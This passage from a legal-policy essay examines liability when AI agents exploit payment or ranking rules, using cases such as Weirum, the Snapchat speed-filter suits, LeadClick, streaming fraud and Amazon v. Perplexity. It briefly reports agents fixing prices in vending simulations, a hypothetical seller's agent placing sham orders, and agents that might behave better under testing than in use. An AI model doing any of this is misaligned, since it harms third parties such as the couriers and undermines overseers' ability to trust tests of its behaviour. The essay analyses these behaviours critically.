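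In California, the seller in the marketplace example could not avoid liability by saying that its agent acted on its own. It could still argue that nobody would have foreseen sham orders, or that the marketplace was at fault for counting cancelled ones. The argument about foreseeability comes close to the defense that California rules out, because an agent's independence is a large part of what makes it hard to predict. A judge would have to let the seller explain why it did not expect the sham orders, but could not accept its surprise alone as a defense.

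AB 316 also does not supply a missing state of mind. In a deceit claim, the couriers would have to prove that the seller knew the orders were false. A seller that says it did not know is denying part of their case, not raising the defence that AB 316 bars. The couriers might argue that the denial is the barred defence in different words, but the section preserves too many arguments for them to be confident of winning. The law is more useful to them in negligence, where the seller might otherwise argue that the agent's conduct was an intervening act that ended the seller's responsibility. A marketplace whose ranking formula uses no AI could still make that argument.

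AB 316 leaves foreseeability open to argument, but foreseeability may not settle who pays. Yao (2026) argues in *Acting with AI* that a general expectation that agents will sometimes go wrong can help establish a duty of care, but that it does not show how to divide fault among several parties.

### The Hawley–Murphy bill

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told senators at a hearing on 30 September 2026 that current law makes it difficult to hold anyone responsible for an agent's hacking when no human intended it. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that Josh Hawley, a Republican senator who disagrees with much of his party on this issue, called for new legislation at the hearing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks argue that existing liability laws are better than new rules, according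 to Stanciuc, but their argument is weak where those laws require an intent that nobody had.

Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy then introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would make operators and developers criminally and civilly liable for hacking by their agents, according to Graham (2026) in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*. The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and set a different test for each party, as 葉 (2026) explains in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*. An operator would be liable if it knew its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss through hacking. A developer would be liable if it failed to take reasonable precautions against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent was capable of it. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could bring cases, including for attempts and conspiracies.

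The developer's test closes much of the gap, because "should have known" does not require proof of what anyone was thinking. It could apply to a company that tests its own agents, since it is both developer and operator. The developer of a leading model would now have difficulty claiming that it had no reason to suspect its model could hack, so most cases would depend on whether its precautions were reasonable. The operator's test leaves more of the gap open. Andrew did not know that his assistant would cancel a stranger's gym booking, so he would probably not be liable even if a court considered the cancellation hacking.

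Murphy has said that executives could go to prison, which raises the concern that led lawmakers to require intent. Courts normally make careless companies pay for the damage they cause, but they much less often imprison someone for failing to notice a risk, and they might insist on stronger proof before doing so. Congress could avoid this difficulty by keeping the "should have known" test for civil claims and requiring at least recklessness for crimes.

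Other proposals focus on compensation. The AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products, according to Senator Hawley's office. The draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.

The Hawley–Murphy bill covers only hacking, and many agents that exploit incentives never hack anything. The vending agents fixed prices by email. The seller's agent orders through the marketplace's ordinary checkout, so the bill would not help the couriers.

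## When is the designer of an incentive liable for what others do?

The bills in Congress cover operators and developers but not the party that wrote the rules. The couriers in the marketplace example could still sue the marketplace for counting cancelled orders towards a shop's rank. The marketplace would reply that it placed no sham orders and that the seller's agent chose to place them. Businesses have made similar arguments in court after people hurt somebody while pursuing a reward the business had offered. Those cases involved people rather than AI agents, and the best known is about a radio contest.

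### The radio contest

In July 1970, the Los Angeles radio station KHJ sent disc jockey Don Steele around the city in a conspicuous red car and announced on air where he was heading. The first listener to reach him and meet a condition, such as answering a question, won a small cash prize. Two teenagers who arrived too late at one stop followed Steele towards the next, competing for position at up to 80 miles an hour. One of them forced another car onto the central divider, where it overturned and killed the driver. The younger teenager stopped briefly to tell a police officer about the crash, then found Steele and collected a prize.

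The driver's family sued. One teenager settled for the limit of his insurance, and a jury awarded $300,000 against the other teenager and KHJ. The Supreme Court of California unanimously upheld the verdict in *Weirum v. RKO General, Inc.* (1975), in an opinion by Justice Mosk.

KHJ argued that it could not have foreseen the death because its contest had never injured anyone. Mosk replied that KHJ was confusing foreseeability with hindsight, and that its argument would leave the first victim of any danger without compensation. KHJ had nearly half the area's teenage audience and was offering money and brief fame to whoever arrived fastest. Steele had noticed cars following him from stop to stop. A jury could reasonably find that young listeners who missed one prize would race for the next.

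KHJ also argued that it was entitled to assume other people would drive carefully. Mosk accepted this only where there is no reason to expect careless driving. If a contest is dangerous because of how people are likely to react to it, their reaction cannot excuse the organiser. He added that KHJ could have entertained its listeners and sold its advertising with a safer contest.

Finally, KHJ invoked the rule that nobody has to control a stranger's conduct without some special relationship. Mosk held that this rule protects people who fail to prevent a danger, whereas KHJ had created one. By the same distinction, a marketplace whose formula rewards sellers for cheating is closer to KHJ than one whose sellers cheat for reasons of their own, which is more like a bystander.

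*Weirum* has limits as a precedent for the couriers. The contest killed someone, while the couriers have only lost money. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the same court held that businesses could not recover purely financial losses after a huge leak drove away their customers. The couriers can use Mosk's reasoning about foreseeability, but they would still have to overcome the rule against recovering pure economic loss. The teenagers also never meant to cause a crash, while the seller's agent places and cancels its orders on purpose.

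### Free choices and intervening acts

That last difference is central to the classic account of intervening acts in *Causation in the Law* (1959), by the Oxford legal scholars H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. They argued that another person's free, deliberate and informed choice usually ends the first party's responsibility. Suppose someone drops a cigarette in dry bracken, and as the flames are dying a stranger pours petrol on them and burns down the forest. There would have been no fire without the cigarette, but most people would say the stranger caused the disaster.

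A person's choice does not end the first party's responsibility if the person acted under threat, acted by mistake, or was too young to understand. Even a free choice may not end it if the first party induced that choice. Someone who pays an arsonist, for example, is responsible for the fire. The first party may also remain responsible if it had a duty to guard against the harm but gave someone the opportunity to cause it. In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator working alone in a house went out for wallpaper and left the door unlocked, and a thief took the owner's jewellery. The English Court of Appeal held the decorator liable, because the point of locking the door was to keep thieves out.

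Rule designers fit these exceptions imperfectly. Hart and Honoré's clearest examples of inducement involve someone who wants the other person to do the harmful act, but KHJ did not want reckless driving, and the marketplace does not want sham orders. The gym booking system fits the second exception well, since a check on who may cancel a booking exists to stop customers from cancelling each other's bookings. The marketplace is a harder case because the obvious reason to ignore cancelled orders is to keep the ranking accurate. The couriers would have to persuade a court that the marketplace also owed them protection from pointless trips.

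American courts often skip this analysis and ask, as Mosk did, whether the defendant should have expected the other person's conduct. This test is more favorable to victims, because even deliberate wrongdoing can be easy to predict.

### Can an AI agent's act break the chain?

Hart and Honoré were writing about human choices, and there is a good case for applying their principle only to those. In law, an AI agent is property. Mukherjee and Chang compare it to an animal, whose victims sue the owner or keeper, and point out that Idaho and Utah have passed statutes denying AI legal personhood. If a butcher leaves scraps on the pavement and a pack of dogs knocks over a passer-by, nobody would excuse the butcher because the dogs made a free choice. Also, when a person's choice ends someone else's responsibility, the person who chose normally becomes responsible instead. An AI agent cannot, so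 if its choice ended someone else's responsibility, the victim might have nobody to sue.

On the opposite view, an agent's own conduct can end the designer's responsibility. In the vending simulations, Claude Fable 5 recognised that price fixing was illegal and later considered proposing it under another name. If a shop manager did the same, a court would readily call it an informed choice. The marketplace did not train, choose or instruct the agent. An intervening event also does not have to be a human act, since a freak storm can end a careless party's responsibility.

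Supporters of this view can also answer the worry that it leaves nobody to sue. The security expert Bruce Schneier argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them (Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*). He cites a 2024 Canadian decision in which Air Canada said that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal disagreed and held the airline to the discount its chatbot had promised. If the seller must answer for its agent as it would for an employee, the marketplace can argue that liability ends with the seller.

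This argument is not enough to clear the marketplace. A court can hold the seller liable for what its agent did without finding that the seller chose it. Roman law similarly held masters liable for the dealings of their slaves, who had no legal personality. Mukherjee and Chang explain that a master was fully liable for a transaction he had ordered, but for other dealings connected with a fund he had let the slave manage, he was liable only up to the fund's value. The seller asked for a better rank and knew nothing about the sham orders, so it made no informed choice to send couriers on false errands. Even if the agent's choice counted, a designer that had rewarded the conduct would still face the exceptions for inducement and opportunity.

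It is more useful to ask whether the formula made the agent's conduct likely. Georgia's courts use a similar test, under which another party's act ends the defendant's responsibility only if the defendant could not foresee it, the defendant did not trigger it, and it was enough by itself to cause the injury. If an agent cancels orders because cancelled orders improve its shop's rank, its conduct is hard to treat as independent of the ranking. Sabotaging a rival shop through a security flaw in the rival's website would be much easier to treat as independent.

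### Snapchat's speed filter

Software companies have tried to avoid liability for rewards by blaming the users who pursued them. Snapchat, an app for sharing photos and videos, used to offer a "speed filter" that printed a user's speed on a picture. It also gave out trophies and other rewards without telling users how to earn them. Many users suspected that a picture taken at 100 miles an hour would earn a reward.

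In September 2015, Georgia driver Christal McGee crashed into Wentworth Maynard's car at 107 miles an hour. According to the Maynards, she had just told her passengers she was trying to reach 100 so she could post the speed on Snapchat. The Maynards sued McGee and the app's maker, Snap. Two lower courts ruled for Snap, partly because McGee had deliberately misused the app.

Georgia's supreme court reversed that decision in *Maynard, et al. v. Snapchat, Inc.* (2022), in an opinion by Justice Colvin. The court held that a manufacturer must take reasonable care to choose a design that reduces foreseeable risks, with no general exception for deliberate misuse by someone else. Misuse can still affect liability, because a court may find that nobody could have expected it or that it was the only legal cause of the injury.

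Colvin contrasted McGee's case with *Modisette v. Apple* (2018), in which a driver had been using FaceTime, Apple's video-calling app. A California court dismissed the claim because nothing Apple did had induced the reckless driving. A phone only gives drivers the opportunity to drive recklessly, but the Maynards argued that Snap's filter, combined with a mysterious reward, gave them a reason to. A marketplace that only lets sellers cancel orders is in Apple's position, but one that also counts the cancelled orders is closer to Snap's.

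Snap's warnings may have hurt its defence as much as they helped. Its terms banned illegal use, and a pop-up told users "Please, DO NOT Snap and drive." The trial judge thought McGee's disregard of these warnings ended Snap's responsibility. On appeal, Colvin listed the warning among the alleged facts suggesting that Snap had foreseen the danger. Marketplaces face the same problem, because a written ban on sham orders helps prove that a seller did wrong but also shows that the marketplace expected them and kept counting them.

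The decision only allowed the Maynards to continue their case. It did not settle whether Snap was ultimately liable, as law professor Eric Goldman stressed in *Snapchat May Have a Duty Not to Design Dangerous Software*. The case is apparently still going on more than ten years after the crash, according to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026).

### Section 230

American platforms have another defence in Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 statute that stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information someone else provided. The Second Circuit explained in *FTC v. LeadClick Media, LLC* (2016) that Congress was reacting to a New York decision that had exposed an online service to liability for a user's defamatory post because the service tried to screen out offensive material. The New York ruling had made it legally safer for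 services not to screen at all.

A platform can use the defence only if it provides an interactive computer service, the claim treats it as a publisher or speaker, and the information at issue comes from someone else. A platform sued over a defamatory review normally meets all three conditions.

A case about Snapchat's speed filter produced an important exception. In May 2017, three young men died in Wisconsin when their car, which had reached 123 miles an hour, hit a tree. One passenger had opened Snapchat minutes earlier to record their speed. The parents of two of the men sued Snap for negligent design, alleging that the company already knew of news articles about the problem, a petition, at least three other accidents and a lawsuit. A trial judge dismissed the case under Section 230.

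In *Lemmon v. Snap*, the Ninth Circuit revived the parents' lawsuit, and Judge Wardlaw (2021) explained why Snap's Section 230 defence failed. Snap plainly provided an interactive computer service, but the parents were suing it as the designer of a product, not as a publisher. Snap could have made the app safer without changing anything its users posted. It had also created both the filter and the reward system itself, so the claim did not depend on information from anyone else. The court did not decide whether Snap had been negligent or had caused the crash.

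Wardlaw also limited the exception, writing that the parents could not have blamed Snap for showing their sons other users' pictures of dangerous driving, even if those pictures had encouraged the boys to speed. The digital rights group EFF emphasised this limit. Goldman (2021), in *The Ninth Circuit's Confusing Ruling Over Snapchat's Speed Filter*, thought Section 230 probably still applies whenever an alleged design defect leads to user content, which would cover most lawsuits against platforms.

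The couriers' claim is closer to the parents'. They don't object to anything the marketplace displays, and it could stop counting cancelled orders without removing any listings. The marketplace would answer that when it ranks shops, it is deciding how prominently to show other people's listings, and courts have often treated such decisions as a publisher's work. That answer is weak against a courier, whose trip is wasted whether or not any shopper sees the ranking, but much stronger against a shopper who trusted a shop because fake reviews had pushed it to the top.

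Juries took design claims further in 2026. In March, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who said their apps had addicted her as a child and damaged her mental health. The same month, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law. Appeals could still overturn these verdicts, and the companies can argue again that Section 230 protects them. The Los Angeles case is only a partial guide to incentive exploitation, because the young woman used the apps and suffered the harm herself, while the couriers never used the ranking and it was someone else's agent that responded to it.

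### Commissions for deceptive sales

The speed filter cases concern physical injury, but in *LeadClick* consumers lost only money, which makes it closer to the couriers' position. LeadClick ran a network of online advertisers for LeanSpa, a company that sold supposed weight-loss products. LeanSpa paid LeadClick $35 to $45 for each customer who signed up for a "free trial", and LeadClick passed 80% to 90% of that on to the advertiser that had sent the customer.

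Many of the advertisers built fake news sites, where invented reporters described testing the products and invented readers praised them. An investigator identified 24 sites that had each sent at least 1,000 customers through the network, and all 24 were fake. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, and the state of Connecticut sued LeadClick. LeadClick answered that it had not written the false claims.

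The Second Circuit ruled against LeadClick. A company is liable for a deceptive scheme if it knows of the deception and either takes part directly or has authority to stop it and doesn't. LeadClick had taken part and had also failed to use its authority to stop the scheme. Its contract required advertisers to submit their pages for approval, and one employee assured an advertiser that fake news pages were "totally fine". Another advised that a claimed loss of 10 to 12 pounds in four weeks was more "realistic" than anything higher. The FTC did not have to prove that LeadClick meant to deceive anyone. Section 230 did not protect LeadClick, because it had helped to develop the false content and was being held liable for its own conduct.

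LeadClick was liable because it knew how its advertisers were earning their commissions and kept paying them. The commission alone would not have been enough, because although it gave everyone in the network a reason to chase sign-ups, ordinary sales commissions create similar incentives. A marketplace would be in a similar position if its staff saw that cancelled orders were raising a shop's ranking and did nothing about it.

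The couriers could not use this route themselves, because only the FTC can enforce the federal statute. A case brought by the FTC might not get their money back either. LeadClick had to hand over all of the $11.9 million LeanSpa had paid it, but in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court removed the agency's usual method of obtaining such orders. A similar case today might stop the conduct but return much less money.

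### Exchanges as designers

American stock exchanges regulate their own members under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). When they act as regulators, nobody can sue them for damages, a protection that other rule designers lack. This immunity is very broad. In one case, investors accused the New York Stock Exchange of deliberately failing to discipline firms for illegal trading and of warning those firms about internal investigations. The exchange was immune even if the accusations were true.

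Exchanges are also businesses that compete for trading. In 2014, investors led by the city of Providence sued seven of them over services for high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. The exchanges sold these firms detailed data feeds and space for their computers next to the exchanges' own. They also offered special order types, some of which stayed hidden and then jumped ahead of other investors' orders. The investors said the exchanges had not fully disclosed the effects of these services and had rigged the market in return for hundreds of millions of dollars in fees.

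In *City of Providence v. Bats Global Markets, Inc* (2017), the Second Circuit restored a suit against stock exchanges that a trial judge had dismissed in 2015. The court held that selling data, computer space and order types is part of running a market, so an exchange that sells them is acting as a regulated business and has no immunity. On this reasoning, investors probably could not sue an exchange for failing to catch a manipulative trading program, but they might be able to sue it for selling a deceptive advantage to whoever runs the program.

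The exchanges also argued that they had at most helped the traders. This was a serious defence because American securities law does not let private investors sue someone merely for assisting a fraud. The Second Circuit accepted the investors' allegation that the exchanges had taken part in the scheme themselves and profited from it. The court did not decide whether SEC approval of a particular service could block a claim, which matters because the SEC approves many exchange rules.

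The investors eventually lost because they could not connect the services to their losses. Their expert, the former high-frequency trader David Lauer, looked at how prices moved just after a trade. If an investor buys at $1.00 and the price immediately falls to $0.99, the investor would have done better to wait. Lauer found that slower firms did worse by this measure when they traded with high-frequency firms than when they traded with each other. He estimated the difference at nearly $480,000 a day in a sample of 100 stocks.

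In March 2022, Judge Furman ruled in *City of Providence v. Bats Global Markets, Inc.* that the investors lacked standing to sue (Insurance Journal, 2022). He excluded Lauer's reports as unreliable and added that they would not have been enough anyway, because Lauer had not tracked which firms used the disputed services. The evidence showed harm from fast traders, but the investors were suing the exchanges.

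Other victims of a bad incentive will also have to prove both that an exploiter harmed them and that it would have behaved differently under a better rule. AI agents may make the second point easier to prove. If the seller's agent recorded that cancelled orders still count towards the ranking, the couriers could use that record to link the formula directly to their wasted trips. Without such a record, they would have to show that sham orders became common only after the marketplace introduced the formula, or stopped when it changed.

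Electricity market operators have a different legal protection, the filed rate doctrine. American courts applying it generally refuse to award damages that would in effect change a rate approved by a regulator. A Californian who overpaid because of the make-whole formula would therefore have had great difficulty suing CAISO for writing it.

### What makes a designer liable

Four conditions recur in these cases, although courts do not give them equal weight. The most basic is control of the reward. KHJ set the prize, Snap built the filter and the trophies, and LeadClick paid the commissions and could reject any advertiser. Controlling the reward makes a company a creator of the risk rather than a bystander. A company that only publishes someone else's ranking would be much harder to sue.

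Knowledge of the abuse matters almost as much, but the standard varies. LeadClick was liable because it actually knew about it. Negligence does not require actual knowledge, only that the defendant should have known, so a designer can be liable for the first injury, as in *Weirum*. Earlier incidents still help a victim's case a great deal, which is why the parents in *Lemmon* listed so many.

Negligence does not formally require the designer to have profited. Mosk weighed KHJ's commercial gain against the danger of the contest and held that the gain could not justify risking people's lives. But profit makes it more believable that the designer took part in the scheme, as it did in the claims against the exchanges. It also weakens the designer's incentive to fix the problem. For example, a marketplace that earns a fee on every order, cancelled or not, has less reason to stop counting cancelled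 orders.

The last condition is that a safer design was feasible, and the couriers have a strong case on this point. Repairing the formula would cost the marketplace $15,000 a year and cut the couriers' loss from $100,000 to $10,000. A court weighing the danger against the cost of avoiding it would probably find the original formula unreasonable once the marketplace knew, or should have known, what sellers' agents were doing. The court would still have to decide whether the couriers could recover a purely financial loss and how much the seller should contribute.

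### The objection that every rule can be gamed

Rule designers can fairly object that people will game almost any rule. A bonus for closing support tickets encourages staff to close them too early, and a royalty for each play of a song encourages fake listeners. If designers had to pay whenever someone exploited a reward, they might stop offering useful ones. A marketplace worried about liability could rank shops by age or sell the top positions, which would protect the couriers but hurt good new shops.

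KHJ raised a version of this objection in 1975. It warned that colleges would soon be liable for injuries to sports fans rushing to buy scarce tickets, and department stores for injuries to shoppers rushing to a sale. Mosk answered that haste at a sale is an unavoidable result of scarcity, whereas KHJ had deliberately started a race on public roads and kept urging the drivers on. That is a good answer for a radio contest, but it does little to help the couriers, because a marketplace ranking is ordinary business and resembles the sale more than the race.

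Negligence law holds designers liable only for abuses they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented. CAISO, for example, had adopted its flawed payment formula after tests and for a sensible reason. Calling CAISO careless for not predicting JPMorgan's first strategy would be judging it with hindsight.

The objection that nobody can write a perfect rule is much weaker once the designer knows about the abuse. CAISO changed its formula soon after tracing the overpayments to it. If it had left the formula alone for another year, it would have been choosing to let electricity customers pay for a flaw it understood. The complaint would then have been about one particular defect that CAISO decided not to fix.

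However, a rule based only on actual knowledge would reward designers for not looking for flaws. That is a good reason to hold them responsible for flaws they should have known about, and AI agents change which flaws those are. Agents may find flaws that no person would have spotted, which favours the designer. But a marketplace can also run agents on a test copy of its own ranking before launch, and one that skipped such a cheap test would struggle to argue that the result was unforeseeable. Testing won't catch everything, so reasonable care may also require the designer to watch for abuse and be able to suspend a reward quickly. The marketplace could, for example, set up an automatic alert for jumps in a shop's cancellations and freeze the shop's rank until someone has checked the cause.

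## Who pays when bots abuse a platform's payment or ranking rules?

Freezing a suspicious shop's rank limits the damage, but somebody has usually lost money by then. Music streaming services have faced this problem for years. They pay musicians according to how often people play their songs, and fraudsters use bots to collect those payments. These bots are simple programs that follow their owners' instructions, not AI agents. Still, like the marketplace in the couriers' example, the services can change the payment rule, charge whoever abused it, or keep the abuser out.

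### The royalty pool

Most streaming services set aside part of each month's revenue for royalties and divide it in proportion to plays, rather than paying a fixed price per play. Suppose the pool is $100,000 and listeners play songs 20 million times, so each play earns half a cent. A band with 200,000 plays receives $1,000. If bots add 5 million plays, the pool stays the same and each play earns only 0.4 cents. The band then receives $800 for the same audience, and the bots' owner receives $20,000, all of which would otherwise have gone to other musicians.

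The service pays out $100,000 either way. It may even gain slightly, because it keeps part of the subscription fees from any paid accounts the bots use. It still has reasons to fight fraud, since record labels demand that it does and advertisers don't want to pay for adverts played only to bots. But unlike Timber Hill, which lost money on each bad trade in Oslo, the service does not lose money on each fake play.

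### Michael Smith's bots

Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, collected more than $8 million in royalties for fake plays between 2017 and 2024. He began by using bots to play his own catalogue, according to Novaknown's *Flagged as Abuse in 2018, Michael Smith's AI-song Bots Kept Getting Paid* (2026). In October 2017, he estimated that he could generate 661,440 plays a day and earn about $1.2 million a year. The indictment shows that he based the daily total on 1,040 accounts each playing 636 songs. To play that many songs in a day, a person would have to listen around the clock and give each one little more than two minutes.

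Smith needed more songs because so many plays of a small catalogue would have stood out. From 2018, a promoter and the head of an AI music company supplied him with thousands of computer-generated tracks a month. AI made the songs and ordinary software played them, but Smith planned the fraud himself, so his case does not raise the problem of an agent that misbehaves without anyone intending it.

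Prosecutors charged Smith in September 2024, alleging that he had collected over $10 million (Neumeister, 2024). In March 2026, he pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud, which carries a maximum of five years in prison, and agreed to forfeit just over $8 million, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Streaming fraud man who pocketed $8m*. Judge John Koeltl sentenced him to 18 months on 6 October 2026 (US Department of Justice, *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison*, 2026). Prosecutors had wanted closer to four years, *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* reports (Cooke, 2026).

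Wire fraud fit Smith's case better than it fit the Mango Markets or Peraire-Bueno cases because Smith had plainly lied. He opened accounts under false identities, paid for them with debit cards issued to nonexistent employees, and denied any fraud when a distributor challenged him. Because he pleaded guilty, no court had to decide whether fake plays from honestly registered accounts would also be fraud.

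Smith's lawyers called the losses "a drop in an ocean" and argued that no individual artist had suffered meaningful harm. That may be true, but small losses add up. If 200,000 musicians and songwriters had shared an $8 million loss equally, each would have lost $40 over seven years. Nobody would sue over $40, so the victims depend on the government to recover the money and pass it on. The government may not be able to recover it all, because Smith told the judge he hoped to repay the money by working in audio production after prison, which suggests he no longer has all of it.

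### What each company could have prevented

In March 2018, Smith's distributor, a company that places independent musicians' songs on streaming services, flagged one of his songs for signs of abuse. In October, it told him that several services had reported abuse and that it planned to remove his music. Novaknown found no record that it did. The warning brought him no penalty and helped him work out how to avoid attention. That same month, he wrote that he needed a huge number of songs with only a few plays each.

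The Mechanical Licensing Collective, which distributes some songwriting royalties in the United States, questioned how Smith could produce so much music so quickly and withheld his payments. That makes it harder for others to argue that nobody could have recognised the fraud at the time.

The streaming services were best placed to detect the bots because they could see the accounts, the payment cards and the hours of listening. In April 2023, Smith's tracks received 80.9 million plays from family plans on YouTube Music, while Taylor Swift's entire catalogue received 9.3 million. Spotify has said it paid only about $60,000 of the $10 million that prosecutors originally alleged. Smith may have had other reasons to concentrate on Spotify's rivals, but the small payout is some evidence that a service could have kept its losses low.

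A different payment formula could have stopped the scheme without any bot detection. By Smith's 2017 estimate, each account would bring in about $97 a month, many times the cost of a place on a family plan. If a service instead divided each subscriber's fee only among the musicians that subscriber played, a bot could never earn more than its own subscription cost. Smith paid for his own accounts, so he would have lost money. SoundCloud introduced a version of this system in 2021. The change would not stop a fraudster who hijacked real people's accounts, and it would also move money between honest musicians, away from those whose fans play music all day.

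The AI music company's legal position depends on what its staff knew. A firm that sells songs to many customers cannot check what each of them does with the music, and a fraudster it turns away can use another generator. The firm should still ask questions about an order for thousands of tracks a month. According to Lewis Silkin's *AI hits a sour note in US streaming fraud lawsuit* (2024), prosecutors described the company's unnamed chief executive as one of Smith's co-conspirators, a more serious allegation than carelessness. If the executive knew what the songs were for, the company's role would resemble that of LeadClick, which kept paying advertisers it knew were deceiving people.

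### Passing on the cost by contract

Spotify has charged labels and distributors for flagrant artificial streaming since 2024. The charge is reportedly about €10 a month for each track on which bots account for more than 90% of plays. Distributors can pass it on to whoever uploaded the track.

A charge per track is well suited to countering schemes like Smith's, which spread fake plays over many songs. If a fraudster earned the $1.2 million a year that Smith hoped for from 200,000 songs, each song would earn about $6 a year, less than a single €10 charge. The fraudster could use fewer songs, but each would then have more plays and be easier to spot.

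The charge also gives distributors a reason to check their customers, because a distributor that cannot collect from a fraudster must pay the charge itself. But an innocent musician may end up paying if a promoter they hired used bots without their knowledge, or if a rival sent bots to their song. A fair contract would therefore let musicians challenge a charge before the distributor collects it.

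The French streaming service Deezer reported in January 2026 that up to 85% of plays of fully AI-generated tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, compared with 8% across its whole catalogue. Deezer excludes plays it identifies as fraudulent from its royalty calculations, which protects other musicians better than recovering the money later. AI-made songs are still a small part of total listening, so banning them would leave most of the fraud in place. If they received 3% of all plays, for example, they would account for only about a third of the fraudulent ones.

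These contracts do little for a musician whose royalties have already fallen. Independent musicians usually deal with a distributor rather than the streaming service, so they may have no contractual right to make the service remove bots. In November 2025, the rapper RBX filed a proposed class action accusing Spotify of ignoring billions of fake plays. Spotify denied that it benefits from artificial streaming. A negligence claim of this kind faces the same obstacle as the couriers' claim, because the musicians have lost only money. The US Copyright Office opened an inquiry into streaming fraud after Smith's sentencing (Houghton 2026, *US Copyright Office Probes Music Streaming Fraud*).

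The marketplace could copy Spotify by charging sellers for suspicious cancellations. This would discourage sham orders, but it would not compensate the couriers unless the marketplace passed the money on to them.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

A platform can also try to keep agents out. Amazon told Perplexity that its shopping agent was not welcome, but Perplexity did not label the agent's visits in a way that let Amazon block them. On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to stop using AI agents to access Amazon's systems and to destroy the data they had collected, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). She thought Amazon would probably win under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

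The Ninth Circuit suspended that order during the appeal and overturned it on 4 August. Judge Milan Smith wrote in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026) that the Act applies to whoever intentionally "accesses" a computer without authorisation. Perplexity's agent sends screenshots of the customer's browser to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions. Only the browser on the customer's computer communicates with Amazon. The court therefore concluded that the customer accesses Amazon, using the agent as a tool. It also worried that Amazon's reading could make customers criminally liable for helping Perplexity gain access.

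Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, but the court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The lawsuit continues before Chesney. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeal court. Amazon had also just begun blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, and telling its users that unauthorised agents breach Amazon's conditions of use. Both moves rely on contract law, which the Ninth Circuit had expressly left available.

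The ruling gives developers some protection from hacking claims, but it does not decide who pays when an agent harms somebody, because the court said it was not addressing whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, the area of law that includes negligence. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) adds that a developer might still be liable for unauthorised access if it has more control over its agent or if its servers contact the website directly. Perplexity's agent also shopped in the ordinary way, and Amazon objected to its presence rather than to any exploitation of a payment or ranking formula.

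### What the AI AGENT Act would require

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act (S. 5051), introduced in July 2026, would limit platforms' power to turn agents away. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, large platforms would have to let users delegate their access to a registered AI agent, which could then shop, post or change account settings on the same terms as the user. Platforms could not favour their own agents and would have to offer outside agents a suitable technical connection. They could still impose security requirements and cut off an agent in appropriate cases, but they would have to report refusals to the FTC, and an agency could review them.

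Companies that provide agents would also have to register with the FTC, follow users' instructions, protect their data, avoid conflicts of interest and foreseeable harm, and keep records that others can audit. The FTC could deregister a provider that broke these rules. In July, the bill was before the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation.

The bill has no rule for dividing losses among users, sellers, platforms and agent providers when an agent exceeds its authority. Its duties mainly protect the agent's own user. An agent that places sham orders to raise a shop's rank might serve its user faithfully while sending couriers on wasted trips. The couriers could at least use the audit records as evidence. But the bill focuses on agents for consumers, so it might not cover a seller's agent. It also doesn't deal with agents that operate a user's browser, as Perplexity's does.

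### Certified delegation

Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, propose a similar compromise, which they call certified delegation. A platform could not refuse an agent merely because it is automated if the agent met a verifiable standard. The user must have authorised the agent and be able to withdraw that permission. The agent must keep auditable records, limit how often it contacts the platform, collect only the data it needs, and meet security requirements. The platform could exclude any agent that fell short.

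They compare this with giving either the platform or the user full control. In their model, the user, the agent's provider and the platform bargain over the value the agent creates. Each receives its Shapley value, which is the average amount it adds to that value across every order in which the three could join the deal.

In a simplified example, a platform's veto stops a worthwhile agent from being built. Suppose the agent would create $90 of value, but its provider must first spend $40 adapting it to the platform. If the platform can block the agent, the user, provider and platform must all agree, and they split the $90 equally. The provider would receive $30 and lose $10, so it does not build the agent, even though the agent would be worth $50 more than it costs. If the user has a protected right to employ the agent, the platform's consent is not needed. The user and the provider then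 receive $45 each, and the provider earns $5 after its costs.

That solves the investment problem. But if the agent also costs other people $60, the provider still earns $5 and has no reason to stop, even though the agent's total effect is harmful. Certification is meant to screen out such agents. Zhang and Xu's simulations suggest that it can work better than giving either side full control, but they chose the inputs for illustration rather than estimating them from real disputes.

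Certification might not catch incentive exploitation. The seller's agent could have the seller's permission, keep perfect records and place orders at a modest pace, and still send the couriers on wasted trips. The standard would also need to test how an agent behaves when a platform rewards harmful conduct. The vending machine simulations suggest such a test is possible, though an agent might behave better during the test than in a real shop.

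### Should platforms answer for the agents they admit?

A platform that insists on choosing which agents may enter should arguably be responsible for its choices. It can exclude agents when others cannot, and it often earns money from the agents it accepts. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (June 2026), published while Amazon's injunction was under appeal, reported concerns that letting platforms veto agents would restrict consumer choice and protect the platforms' advertising revenue. Holding platforms liable would make it harder for them to justify a veto on safety grounds and then disclaim responsibility when an agent they approved causes harm.

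However, making platforms liable for every agent they approve would go too far. Their safest response would be to admit only their own agents, and Amazon already has some. They might also avoid inspecting agents closely in case inspection counted as approval, a problem much like the one that prompted Section 230.

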